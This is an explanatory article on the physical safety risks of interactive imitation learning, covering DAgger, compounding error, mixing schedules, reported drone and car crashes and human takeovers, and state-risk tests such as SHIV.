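# Safety risks of interactive imitation learning: when a robot gathers data by running its own unfinished policy

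## How a robot learns by imitation, and why it is allowed to act before it is ready

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person, or a program that already does the task well, demonstrates the task, and a learning algorithm fits a model that reproduces the behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot easily write down what they want, or cannot predict how the robot and its surroundings will respond. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) gives an example of each. A car has to weigh staying on the road against avoiding other vehicles, and a robot arm has to grasp an object in clutter without an accurate model of how the other objects will move.

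In interactive imitation learning, the robot also runs a partly trained model while data are still being collected, and the teacher supplies the correct actions for the situations that result. This corrects a weakness of learning from demonstrations alone, but it means an unfinished controller moves a real machine. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) count both demonstrations and feedback from real execution among the sources of training experience. They also note that a failed real attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan.

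### The terms, on a car keeping to its lane

One example is a car that has to stay in its lane, using a forward camera and a computer that sets the steering five times a second. The car's *state* at each moment includes its position and angle in the lane, its speed, and the bend ahead. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the camera image to a steering angle. The *supervisor* is the human driver whose steering the policy should copy, though in other set-ups it is a scripted controller or a planning program. The policy in training is the *learner*.

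A *demonstration* is a recording of the supervisor driving, stored as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, which also produces a sequence of states. A *label* is the steering angle the supervisor considers right in a given state, whether or not the car uses it.

The engineer cares about how well the robot does the task, such as whether it leaves the lane or hits something, but the training algorithm often has no access to that information. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) instead have the algorithm minimise a *surrogate loss*, which measures how far the learner's action is from the supervisor's. The crudest version is 0 when the two actions match and 1 when they differ. For steering, the squared difference is more natural. If the supervisor would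 steer three degrees left and the learner steers one degree left, the squared loss is 4, whether the car is on an empty straight road or beside a concrete barrier.

### Behaviour cloning and the missing recoveries

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. The supervisor drives, the computer records, and an ordinary supervised-learning algorithm finds the policy with the lowest average surrogate loss on the recorded states. The learner does not drive until training is over.

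A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, which caused a problem when Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training it in about five minutes while a person drove at roughly four miles per hour. The network would occasionally stray when driving by itself, but the training data contained no examples of how to recover because the person had kept to the centre of the road.

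To supply the missing states, he used software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side or up to 6 degrees askew. A simple steering model calculated the correction for each. This method depended on knowing exactly how the camera sat relative to the ground, and there is no such formula for a robot arm in a heap of objects. A more direct remedy is for the driver to switch learning off, steer off course, then switch learning back on so the network can observe the correction. Interactive Systems Labs, in its lecture slides, calls this time-consuming and unreliable, and warns that it can be dangerous in traffic.

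The underlying problem is called *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts. Laskey splits the learner's expected loss on its own rollouts into two parts. The first is the loss on the kind of states the data came from, which is the usual generalisation error of machine learning. The second is the change in loss when the learner's own states replace those, which is the covariate shift. Testing a lane-keeping policy on demonstrations held back from training measures only the generalisation error, so a policy can pass that test and still leave the road.

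*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several possible causes of the initial deviation: a network too small to reproduce the supervisor's decisions, too few demonstrations, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors and delayed control signals. Each takes the car slightly off the supervisor's route. The policy has less training data there, so it makes more errors and the car drifts further away.

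More demonstrations of the same kind do not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track where the kart could fall off at any point. When they trained it only on the human's laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., their supervisor was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position absent from the demonstrations, and stayed there.

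### How errors grow with the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the supervisor's, averaged over the states the supervisor visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then

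J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the learner has at most about an ε chance of making its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake takes the car somewhere the data do not cover and the car never gets back, so each remaining step, of which there are at most T, adds 1 to the total cost. Multiplying the number of steps, the chance of a first mistake at each step, and the maximum cost that follows gives T × ε × T.

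Suppose T = 100, which is 20 seconds of driving at five steering commands a second, and ε = 0.01. Then T²ε is 100. If errors did not compound, because the car returned to the supervisor's route immediately after every mistake, the expected extra cost would be Tε, which is 1.

The figure of 100 is the maximum possible total cost over 100 steps, since each step has a cost of at most 1. At these values the bound therefore rules nothing out, and it should not be read as a prediction. Computing the bad case directly is more informative. With a 1% chance of error per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 63%, and if every step from the first error onwards has a cost of 1, the expected total is about 37. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same T and ε. The quadratic growth is easier to see with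 a better learner. At ε = 0.0001, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the bound from 1 to 4, while the cost without compounding would double from 0.01 to 0.02.

This bound describes the worst case. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, but it may not on a wide road that leaves room for error. The theorem also fits steering poorly because it measures error by exact matches. A learner that outputs an angle almost never reproduces the supervisor's angle to the last decimal, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

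Later theory deals directly with continuous actions, for which compounding error can be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when supervisor and learner are both simple policies and the system looks benign. With discrete actions, it grows at most polynomially. The paper offers evidence that more sophisticated policy representations reduce the problem, and shows that behaviour cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. But if the system may be unstable, so that small deviations grow by themselves, no method without interaction avoids exponential growth in the worst case. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason for letting a robot act during training.

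### DAgger, step by step

The quantity that matters is the learner's loss on the states the learner itself reaches. Nobody can calculate in advance which states those are, since they depend on the policy and on dynamics that are unknown and complicated. Ross and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that one can only sample them, by executing the policy. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds. For the car it goes as follows:

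1. The supervisor drives. The computer stores the visited states with the supervisor's steering and trains a first policy on them, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy drives the car for a rollout of T steps, and the computer stores every state the car passes through.
3. The supervisor labels each of those states with the steering angle that would have been right.
4. The computer adds the labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
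5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the second policy drifts towards the verge, the third is trained on labelled examples from near the verge. Under suitable conditions, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Step 2 has an optional refinement, the *mixing probability* β. At each step of a rollout, the car executes the supervisor's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. Santana points out that the formula describes a random switch between two steering angles, although it looks like a weighted average of them. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round a plain demonstration. Afterwards β can shrink by a constant factor each round or drop straight to 0, and they report that the immediate drop often performs best in practice.

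Ross and colleagues present β as a way to get better data, because the earliest policies make many mistakes and visit states that stop mattering once the policy improves. In the Mario game, halving β each round gave a slightly longer average run than dropping it to 0 (3,030 versus 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long), perhaps because the supervisor's occasional actions got Mario unstuck. Santana instead describes β as a safety measure that reduces the risk of catastrophic errors in early rounds.

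Switching between the supervisor and the learner reduces the learner's share of the driving but provides only weak protection, because the switch depends on the round number and chance, not on where the car is. If β halves each round, it is 0.125 in round four, and the learner then has about an even chance of steering through any given second without any action from the supervisor.

### The label does not steer the car

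The gap between steps 2 and 3 of DAgger is what matters for safety. Suppose that in the second round the car is drifting towards the right-hand verge and the learner outputs "straight ahead". With β at 0, the wheels stay straight. The supervisor's label, five degrees left, goes into the dataset but has no effect on the car until the computer trains another policy and someone starts another run. Laskey reports that, for physical robots, people usually supply such labels while watching a video of the execution, and by then the rollout has ended, safely or not. The supervisor also never sees what the correction would have done, which makes it harder to choose the right label.

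An unfinished policy's mistakes don't matter much in a game, because the game can undo them, but nothing resets a van that leaves the road. When Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a kart-driving policy, the game put the kart back in the centre of the track each time it fell off, and the run went on. After 15 rounds, the policy kept the kart from ever falling off.

### Who should act while the robot collects data

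Researchers have proposed four ways to decide who controls the robot during data collection. The learner can act throughout, as in DAgger with β at 0 after the first round, because only its own rollouts reliably reach the states it will have to handle. The supervisor can also act throughout, as in plain behaviour cloning or Laskey's variant, which adds random disturbances to the supervisor's commands so that the demonstrations include recoveries. The other two methods divide control using a *gate*, the rule or person that decides at each moment whose action the robot executes. An automatic gate lets the learner act until an alarm goes off, typically because a statistical test has flagged the current state as risky. With a human gate, the learner acts until a person watching takes over, and the part of the rollout that person controls is called an *intervention*.

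## How an unfinished policy drives a robot into damaging states

An unfinished policy can wreck a robot with a single bad command or through a series of errors that each look harmless. Once a small error has taken the robot outside the demonstrated states, covariate shift tends to make the next error larger. The policy's neural network outputs an action for any image, but no training example has penalised wrong actions in those unfamiliar states. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues describe a forest drone that came closer to trees than its pilot ever had, where it needed hard turns that the demonstrations lacked. If the errors keep growing, the robot reaches a state from which no action can prevent the damage. The supervisor's labels cannot stop this because they take effect only after retraining.

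### A car that leaves the road in one second

In a hypothetical example, the demonstrations cover positions up to 0.2 m either side of the lane centre, the edge of the road is 1.5 m from the centre, and the policy steers ten times a second. It steers well within the range covered by the demonstrations, but outside that range every command increases the car's offset from the centre by 20%. A gust of wind pushes the car to 0.25 m from the centre, just outside the range.

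After n steps the offset is 0.25 × 1.2ⁿ metres. It reaches 0.62 m after five steps, 1.29 m after nine and 1.55 m after ten, so the car is off the road one second after the gust. The first step adds 5 cm and the tenth adds 26 cm. The growth rate matters far more than the initial offset. If the gust pushed the car only to 0.21 m, it would leave the road just one step later, but if the offset grew by 5% a step, the car would stay on the road for about 3.7 seconds.

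How fast errors grow depends on the machine as well as the policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains compounding error through stability, meaning how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that errors can compound even in a system that settles by itself after a nudge. The proof uses two systems that both settle if left alone, but whose supervisors steer them differently. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two apart, so a learner that copies the supervisor closely may make corrections that destabilise the system it is controlling. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands gave larger errors at first, but the errors did not build up, and the final result was better than that of any learned policy.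 The system was designed to be difficult, so the result shows that a policy can create its own instability, but not how often that happens on real robots.

### When no action avoids the harm

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) defines this region as the set of states from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does. Its example is a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer prevent the crash by braking or steering. The region grows quickly with speed, because stopping distance increases with the square of speed. For a robot that moves very slowly, the region is hardly larger than the obstacle. *Inevitable collision states* uses much the same definition and also allows for moving obstacles. Other kinds of damage also become unavoidable before they happen, for example when a gripper lets go of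 a glass.

The lane example also has a point of no return. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that hard steering can slow the car's sideways motion by at most 4 m/s². If the offset grows by 20% every tenth of a second, the sideways speed in metres per second is about 1.8 times the offset in metres. At 0.90 m from the centre, the car is moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. It needs 0.33 m to stop the drift and has 0.60 m left before the edge. One step later, at 1.07 m, it needs 0.48 m and has only 0.43 m. The point of no return is at about 1.05 m, when the car is still on the road and 45 cm from the edge.

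That figure assumes a perfect driver who reacts instantly, since LaValle's definition covers every possible sequence of actions. A driver who takes half a second to respond must notice the problem by the time the car is 0.42 m off centre. If nobody can take over and the policy keeps steering the same way, the outcome is already determined when the car is 0.25 m off centre.

The point of no return is also hard to locate, and LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine it accurately. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a method that separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones by calculating what the robot can still reach, given its speed, its direction and the limits of its motors. The calculation takes too much computation to repeat for every new scene, so Derajić trains neural networks in advance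 to approximate it. In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, this avoided collisions better than rules based on distance alone. But the separation is valid only under the assumed models of the robot and the obstacles, and engineers often turn to imitation learning because they have no good model.

### What the mixing probability buys

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary DAgger as a comparison. The mixing probability β, which is the supervisor's chance of acting at each step, started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round. The table shows how this schedule affects control of the car. The last column covers a rollout of 100 steps, or ten seconds at 10 Hz.

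| Round | β | Learner's share of steps | Chance that the learner controls five given steps in a row | Chance of at least one such run in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.008% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 28% | 0.16% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 39% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 48% | 2.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 56% | 5.3% | 93% |
| Any round with β = 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The coin toss protects the car by breaking up the learner's runs of control. In the lane example, the offset reaches the road edge only because the learner gives ten bad commands in a row. Suppose that each of the supervisor's commands shrinks the offset by 20%. In round one, where the supervisor acts on 85% of steps, the offset then typically shrinks by about 15% a step. If the policy stayed as bad as at the start, the offset would typically stop shrinking once the learner's share of steps reached 55%, and that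 share is 56% by round five. The schedule therefore relies on the policy having improved by then.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *DropoutDAgger* that the coin toss ignores where the car is, so even a highly unsafe action goes ahead with probability 1 − β. They argue that the learner should have less room to deviate from the supervisor when the robot is near an unsafe state, which no fixed coin toss can provide. When they tested DAgger on a simulated running robot, with β falling by 37% a round, the combined system did worse than the supervisor alone. They counted this as a loss of safety, although the score measured how far the robot ran, not whether it would have broken anything.

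Keeping β high would be safer, but it defeats the purpose, because at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose a good value in advance for an arbitrary task, and they add that a satisfactory compromise may not exist. Testing values on a physical robot exposes it to the risk that β is supposed to limit.

The original analysis of DAgger shows how sharp the conflict is. Ross and colleagues bound the difference between the states visited in mixed rollouts and those the learner would visit alone. From the probability that the learner acts at all T steps, (1 − β)^T, they derive a bound of 2Tβ. Since the difference can never exceed 2, the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. For a rollout of 100 steps, β must be below 0.01, so the supervisor acts less than once per rollout on average. The bound is cautious, and mixed rollouts with a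 higher β can still supply useful data. But the guarantee for the final policy also requires the average β to approach zero over the rounds, so the supervisor's protection must eventually disappear.

### Switching can itself cause trouble

Two controllers that each keep a vehicle stable on their own can make it unstable when control alternates between them. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the mathematics. In an invented example, a car's state consists of two errors, its offset from the lane centre and its heading error, both in arbitrary units. At each step, the policy in control halves both errors. Policy A also adds twice the old heading error to the offset, while policy B adds twice the old offset to the heading error.

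Suppose the car starts with an offset of 0 and a heading error of 1. Under A alone, the offset peaks at 2 and then dies away, reaching 0.04 after ten steps. B alone is just as stable. But if the car executes A, then B, then A, the offset is 9 after three steps, and it keeps growing if the alternation continues. This happens because A turns heading error into more offset, and B turns offset into more heading error.

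Slower switching solves this. Shorten and colleagues explain that a system made of stable parts stays stable if enough time passes between switches. In the example, ten steps of A would remove nearly all the error before B took over. DAgger picks the controller at random, with no minimum time between switches. At 10 Hz, the schedule in the table would switch control about two and a half times a second in round one and almost five times a second in round five. Shorten and colleagues also note that the right switching pattern can stabilise systems that are unstable on their own, but a random pattern guarantees neither stability nor instability.

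A human supervisor also has to drive a car that only sometimes responds to the steering wheel. In round five, the wheel would work on 44% of steps, chosen at random. Kelly and colleagues expect the driver to experience this as a delay in the steering. People who sense that they have lost some control tend to respond more strongly, which Kelly and colleagues compare to pilot-induced oscillation, where a pilot's overcorrections make an aircraft swing back and forth. The computer stores the exaggerated steering as labels, so the next policy may also learn to overcorrect. Setting β to 0 removes the switching, but then the car doesn't respond to the driver at all.

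Kelly and colleagues found in driving simulations that DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, and they suspect that the apparent steering delay had degraded the labels. The experiment did not isolate that cause, because the learner's share of control was also rising, which changed the states it visited.

### Early rounds and the search for mistakes

The policy is least reliable in the first rounds, when it has the least data. *TubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the learner is especially likely to propose unsafe or catastrophic actions at this stage. A driving policy has so far been trained on only a narrow range of states, with few examples of how to return to that range after leaving it. To avoid collecting rollouts in states that no competent policy reaches, Kelly and colleagues trained their first policy on 10,000 labels from human driving before letting it act, then added about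 2,000 labels in each of five rounds.

A gradually falling β fits this pattern, since it gives the learner the least control when it is at its worst. Dropping β to 0 after the first round instead gives full control to a policy trained only on demonstrations. *Easy-IIL* (2026), a method for robot arms, limits the learner by location, disabling its actions close to the target object, where the arm has to be more precise and can fail more easily.

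Later policies make fewer mistakes, but operators still run them to find the mistakes that remain. A rollout that stays inside the familiar band mostly yields labels for states the data already cover. In the lane example, the rollout that left the road yielded ten labelled states between 0.25 m and 1.29 m, where the demonstrations had none. In *I3L* (2026), a method for mobile robots with arms, the operators retrain the policy after each round and run it again to target its remaining failures.

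Safety and data collection therefore conflict within a single rollout. If the supervisor takes over at 0.4 m, the car stays on the road and the dataset gains a recovery from that point, but it still has no examples from there to the road edge. That gap is harmless as long as no later policy drifts past 0.4 m.

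## Crashes and near-crashes on record

Published accounts of real robots crashing during interactive training are scarce and rarely include a count. Takeovers, in which a person stops the robot before it hits something, appear more often. The clearest comparisons of crash numbers come from simulators. Papers often use "failure" for real crashes, simulated crashes and takeovers alike. They also use it for crashes of a finished policy under test, which belong in a separate category because the robot is no longer gathering training data.

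### The forest drone

The fullest account on real hardware is a 2013 study in which Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach a quadrotor to fly between trees. The drone weighed 420 g and measured 30 cm by 30 cm. It sent images from a front camera over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which returned commands ten times a second. The policy controlled only sideways velocity. Forward speed and altitude were constant, so the drone could swerve around a tree but not slow down for it.

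Training began indoors, among plastic trees, at 0.35 m/s. In each of three rounds, the drone flew through the same 11 layouts: one empty, three with one obstacle and seven with two. In the layout that Ross and colleagues illustrate, the controllers from the first and second rounds each failed to avoid an obstacle, and the third avoided both obstacles. The share of layouts in which the pilot had to intervene, which they plot but do not state in the text, fell from round to round, and after the third round the pilot did not need to intervene in any layout.

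From the second round onwards, the learner flew the drone while the pilot supplied labels with a joystick. Applying DAgger strictly would have required labels even for crashes, so Ross and colleagues let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing to avoid crashes "as much as possible". As a result, the dataset covered only the states that the pilot considered safe enough to continue from. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds under this restriction as long as the algorithm can learn some policy that stays within the safe region.

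The pilot also had trouble keeping up. If the drone suddenly turned towards a nearby tree, the correct label was a quick turn the other way, but the drone had moved on by the time the pilot gave it. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by letting the pilot label a slowed-down replay, which can fix late labels but can't help the pilot take over in time during a flight.

Outdoors, a light tether restrained the drone during training and testing. Ross and colleagues trained one controller in a park and another in a dense forest, again over three rounds each. In the forest they used a newer model with a sharper camera.

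| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | about 1 per 12 × 12 m | about 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
| Flight distance in training | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Flight distance in the final test | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure, final controller | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, ignoring failures from the narrow view or from branches and leaves | about 120 m | about 120 m |
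| Human pilot | over 220 m, avoiding every tree | about 80 m per failure |

After the first round in the park, the drone sometimes flew at large trees in plain view. This became rare in later rounds, but other failures persisted. The narrow field of view accounted for 29.3% of failures in the park. After turning away from one tree, the drone could react to a second by moving sideways into the first, which the camera no longer showed. Branches and leaves, which the pilot also struggled to make out in the images, accounted for another 31.7%. So about three in five failures had more to do with the limits of the camera images than with a lack of recovery examples in the training data. Ross and colleagues suggest giving the drone a wider field of view or some memory of recent images.

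The paper gives no total number of failures, but its percentages allow an estimate. In the dense forest, the shares by cause are consistent with 12 failures after the first round, 17 after the second and 11 after the third. These are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the published figures, and 11 is close to the 10 or so expected from a 400 m test at about 40 m per failure. The first two controllers flew while the pilot gathered data for the next round. If these estimates are right, about 29 failures happened during training and 11 in the final test.

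It isn't clear how many of the 29 failures ended with the drone hitting something. Ross and colleagues call them crashes in one chart caption, but a pilot could also end a flight by taking over, and they don't report how often the drone was damaged. The increase from 12 to 17 matches their remark that the controller got slightly worse in the second round. Under DAgger's theory, policies improve on average over the rounds, but individual rounds can be worse, so a pilot cannot assume that the next policy will be safer than the last.

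### Takeovers on cars and robot arms

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017) used DAgger on a real car on a dirt track. The learner and the supervisor shared control through a mixing probability that fell exponentially from round to round. When the car was about to crash, an operator overrode it with a stop button or a radio transmitter. The team excluded those rollouts from training, so the data didn't include the driving that led up to each averted crash.

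The car did sometimes hit things. Soft plastic tubes, not anchored to the ground, lined the track, and the paper mentions that the track's boundaries shifted "after car crashes" to explain why driving conditions varied between experiments. It doesn't give the number of crashes or say whether they happened in training or testing, so the remark establishes that there were real collisions but not that an unfinished policy caused them. The paper also shows a crash by a behaviour-cloned policy trained on 9,000 samples, but that was during a test run.

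Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, trained a small radio-controlled car to drive around a campus. They limited its speed to roughly walking pace, and a person took over whenever a mistake seemed likely. They argue that letting an imperfect policy act freely might endanger pedestrians, but this explains their caution and doesn't mean the car hit anyone. Unlike the team with the dirt track, they kept the data from just before each takeover, because the operator needs time to react and a mistake usually starts several steps before anyone corrects it. The car's computer stored a short history of images and commands, and the algorithm then changed the stored commands using the difference between the learner's action and the operator's at the moment of takeover.

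*Recova* (2026) measures how much human help a robot arm's policy needed over four rounds of DAgger on drawing a mahjong tile. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The samples are small and leave out episodes that the operators discarded. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11% of the combined station time.

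Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, retrained a policy while it was running a real two-armed robot, with a person in a virtual-reality set-up ready to take over. On one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, they kept 41 episodes containing 21.6 minutes of motion. The person was in control for 3.69% of the recorded steps, or about 48 seconds. That figure covers only episodes the operator confirmed as successful, because the system discarded those that failed, timed out or ended in a stop. A session with several hard collisions could therefore produce the same figure as a session with none. Gu and colleagues list a safety stop as one way a test rollout can end, but they don't report the number of safety stops in testing or training, or the number of breakages.

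These takeovers should not all count as averted crashes. The drone pilot and the car operators intervened to prevent a collision. A robot arm's operator may step in because the arm has dropped a part or keeps missing the holder, and the worst outcome might have been a failed attempt.

### Crashes in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can let crashes happen and count them. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this with a simulated quadrotor in *PLATO*, comparing DAgger with a method in which a planner always flies in place of the learner during training. At every step, the planner uses a model of the vehicle to plan a good course of action over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state.

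A planner that simply flew well would produce ordinary demonstrations, with all the problems of behaviour cloning. PLATO therefore makes the planner imitate its own student to a limited extent. At each step, the planner minimises

expected future cost + λ × D(planner's action, learner's action),

where the cost penalises collisions and departures from the desired flight, and D measures how much the two controllers' choices of action differ (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action distributions). With λ = 0, the planner ignores the learner. As λ grows, it copies the learner more closely, and in the limit the method becomes DAgger with β at 0 after the first round. In between, the drone drifts towards states that the learner would reach, but when the learner's choice would lead into a tree, the collision cost outweighs the imitation term and the planner swerves. The labels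 come from a second calculation without the imitation term, so the learner doesn't train on copies of its own mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues suggest setting λ by starting at 0 and increasing it until the flying starts to get worse. They tested their method in a winding canyon and a dense forest, training each method ten times. They ran DAgger with four schedules for β. One dropped β to 0 immediately after the first round, and the other three lowered it steadily, reaching 0 a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, or at the end.

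PLATO averaged fewer than one crash per training round, about the same as the planner flying without any imitation. DAgger began to crash a "substantial number" of times once β fell. A carefully chosen schedule for β reduced these crashes, and some versions of DAgger eventually learned policies about as good as PLATO's, but they took longer and crashed considerably more during training. Kahn and colleagues show the exact crash counts only as plotted curves.

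The gap in crashes between DAgger and PLATO was clearest when Kahn and colleagues moved the drone from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. A policy trained only in the canyon could not fly in the forest, and DAgger had already handed control to the learned policy, so the drone crashed many times. PLATO still averaged fewer than one crash per episode because its planner could override the learned policy in unfamiliar places. Kahn and colleagues imagine a similar change for a real drone that learns on several floors of a building and then reaches one with walls of a different colour.

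PLATO's low crash rate depends on the information given to its planner. During training, the planner has the vehicle's true position and speed, the locations of the obstacles and at least a rough model of how the vehicle moves, while the learner has only laser readings or a small camera image. A simulator supplies all of the planner's information, but for a real drone someone would have to install motion capture or provide an accurate map. The results support replacing the learner with a planner that has this information, but they don't show how often a human supervisor would have prevented the same crashes.

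*Iterative Noise Injection for Scalable Imitation Learning* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) is another frequently cited source on the dangers of learner rollouts. It presents DART, which adds disturbances to the supervisor's commands. Its introduction cites no crash. For the physical danger, it refers to *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), which tested SafeDAgger, a method with an automatic gate, in a car-racing simulator and measured damage per lap there.

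DART's comparison with DAgger was also simulated. On a humanoid that had to move forward without falling, the policies that DAgger ran while gathering data scored over 80% below the supervisor, while DART's supervisor, acting with added noise, scored only 5% below its normal level. The score measures overall performance, so it indicates that the robot behaved much worse during DAgger's training, but not how often it fell. On a real Toyota robot that pushed objects aside in a cupboard, Laskey and colleagues compared DART with behaviour cloning and did not run DAgger.

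### Why the record is thin

Much of the research puts no hardware at risk. In PLATO and in DART's comparison with DAgger, both the robot and the supervisor were programs. Other studies use human supervisors with simulated robots. Gao and colleagues describe a test of ThriftyDAgger, another method with an automatic gate, in which ten participants supervised simulated peg-insertion robots while also playing a memory game. The test was realistic about divided attention, but a late takeover could not break anything.

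Simulation also makes failures reusable. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a competition entry for folding clothes with two robot arms. During the simulated round, the program saved the complete physical state of the scene when the predicted chance of success dropped sharply. A person could later reload the spoiled fold, spend a few seconds correcting it by remote control and hand it back to the policy. This meant nobody had to prevent the failure, but a real robot with a bent gripper can't be reset this way.

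On real machines, precautions prevent crashes that would otherwise be recorded. When an operator uses a stop button to take over before a likely crash, nobody can be certain what the learner would have done next. The drone's tether, the soft track boundaries and the walking-pace speed limit reduce the harm from whatever the operator misses. A low number of crashes in a training session therefore reflects the operator and the safety equipment as well as the policy.

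Reporting habits also leave gaps in the record. The dirt-track team and Gu and colleagues had practical reasons for leaving bad episodes out of the training data, but neither account separately tallies what happened in them. The accounts therefore don't establish whether any damage went unreported or how common it was. Some teams already keep the kind of log that would help, though for tests of trained policies. The evaluation protocol in *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a study of industrial robot arms, has a category for collisions with the surroundings, the robot itself or its other arm. After such a collision, the operators halt the robot and return it to its home position before continuing. They record collisions separately from cases in which the robot gets stuck or leaves the objects in a state it cannot recover from.

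## Two tests for a risky state: distance from the training data and high surrogate loss

Collision logs record damage only after it happens, so preventing damage requires a warning sign that the algorithm can compute while the robot is moving. Imitation learning algorithms often have no model of the robot or list of dangerous situations, but they have the training states, their labels and the current policy. Researchers have derived two warning signs from these: how far the current state is from the training data, and how badly the policy reproduces the supervisor's actions near that state.

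SHIV (Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention), an algorithm that Laskey and colleagues published in 2016, combines the two tests. DAgger needs a label for every state the learner visits, which is tedious for a person to provide. SHIV reduces the supervisor's work by requesting labels only in the states it classes as risky. Laskey gives the full account in his thesis.

### What makes a state risky

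In Laskey's definition, a state is risky if at least one of these holds:

- few training states lie near it
- the current policy has a high surrogate loss there

All other states count as safe, meaning that the policy will probably do what the supervisor would have done. This definition doesn't mention collisions, so it may not identify physically dangerous states.

The policy's action is more likely to be wrong in a state far from the training data, because no label has corrected it there. The action may still be right if the pattern in the data extends to that state.

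High loss, by contrast, indicates that the policy had examples to learn from but failed to fit them, either because the model is too simple or because the labels contradict each other. Suppose a driver reaches a fork and steers 20 degrees left in half the demonstrations and 20 degrees right in the other half. If the camera image is the same each time, the policy with the lowest squared loss outputs the average, which is straight ahead into the divider. Its squared loss is 400 on each example, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce it.

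The distance test misses the fork because the car's state there is close to many training examples. It can also raise a false alarm on a straight road with verges of an unfamiliar colour, where the camera image is far from anything in the training set but the policy may still steer well. Neither test can therefore replace the other.

Computing the loss at a new state requires the supervisor's action there, which is the label SHIV is designed to avoid requesting. SHIV instead uses the loss at training states, which are already labelled, and assumes that the policy's errors extend to neighbouring states. If the policy is wrong at ten training states around the fork, SHIV classes a new state among them as risky. The assumption fails where the right action changes abruptly. A distant pedestrian may alter only a few pixels of an image, so the image remains close to many training images that the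 policy handles correctly, even though the right action has changed from driving on to braking.

### Drawing a boundary around the data

Estimating the density of the training data at every point would show whether a state has enough neighbours, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image can have thousands. Measuring the distance to the nearest training states is simpler, but Laskey points out that this would treat a few outliers as normal if they were close together.

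SHIV uses a one-class support vector machine, a method that Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) introduced in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of points, whereas the one-class version finds a small region that contains most of a single set of points. It then classifies a new point only as inside or outside that region, which is easier than estimating a density.

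The method needs a measure of similarity between two states, called a kernel. SHIV uses the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the states and σ is the kernel width. Two identical states have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to 0.61 at a distance of one kernel width and to 0.01 at three.

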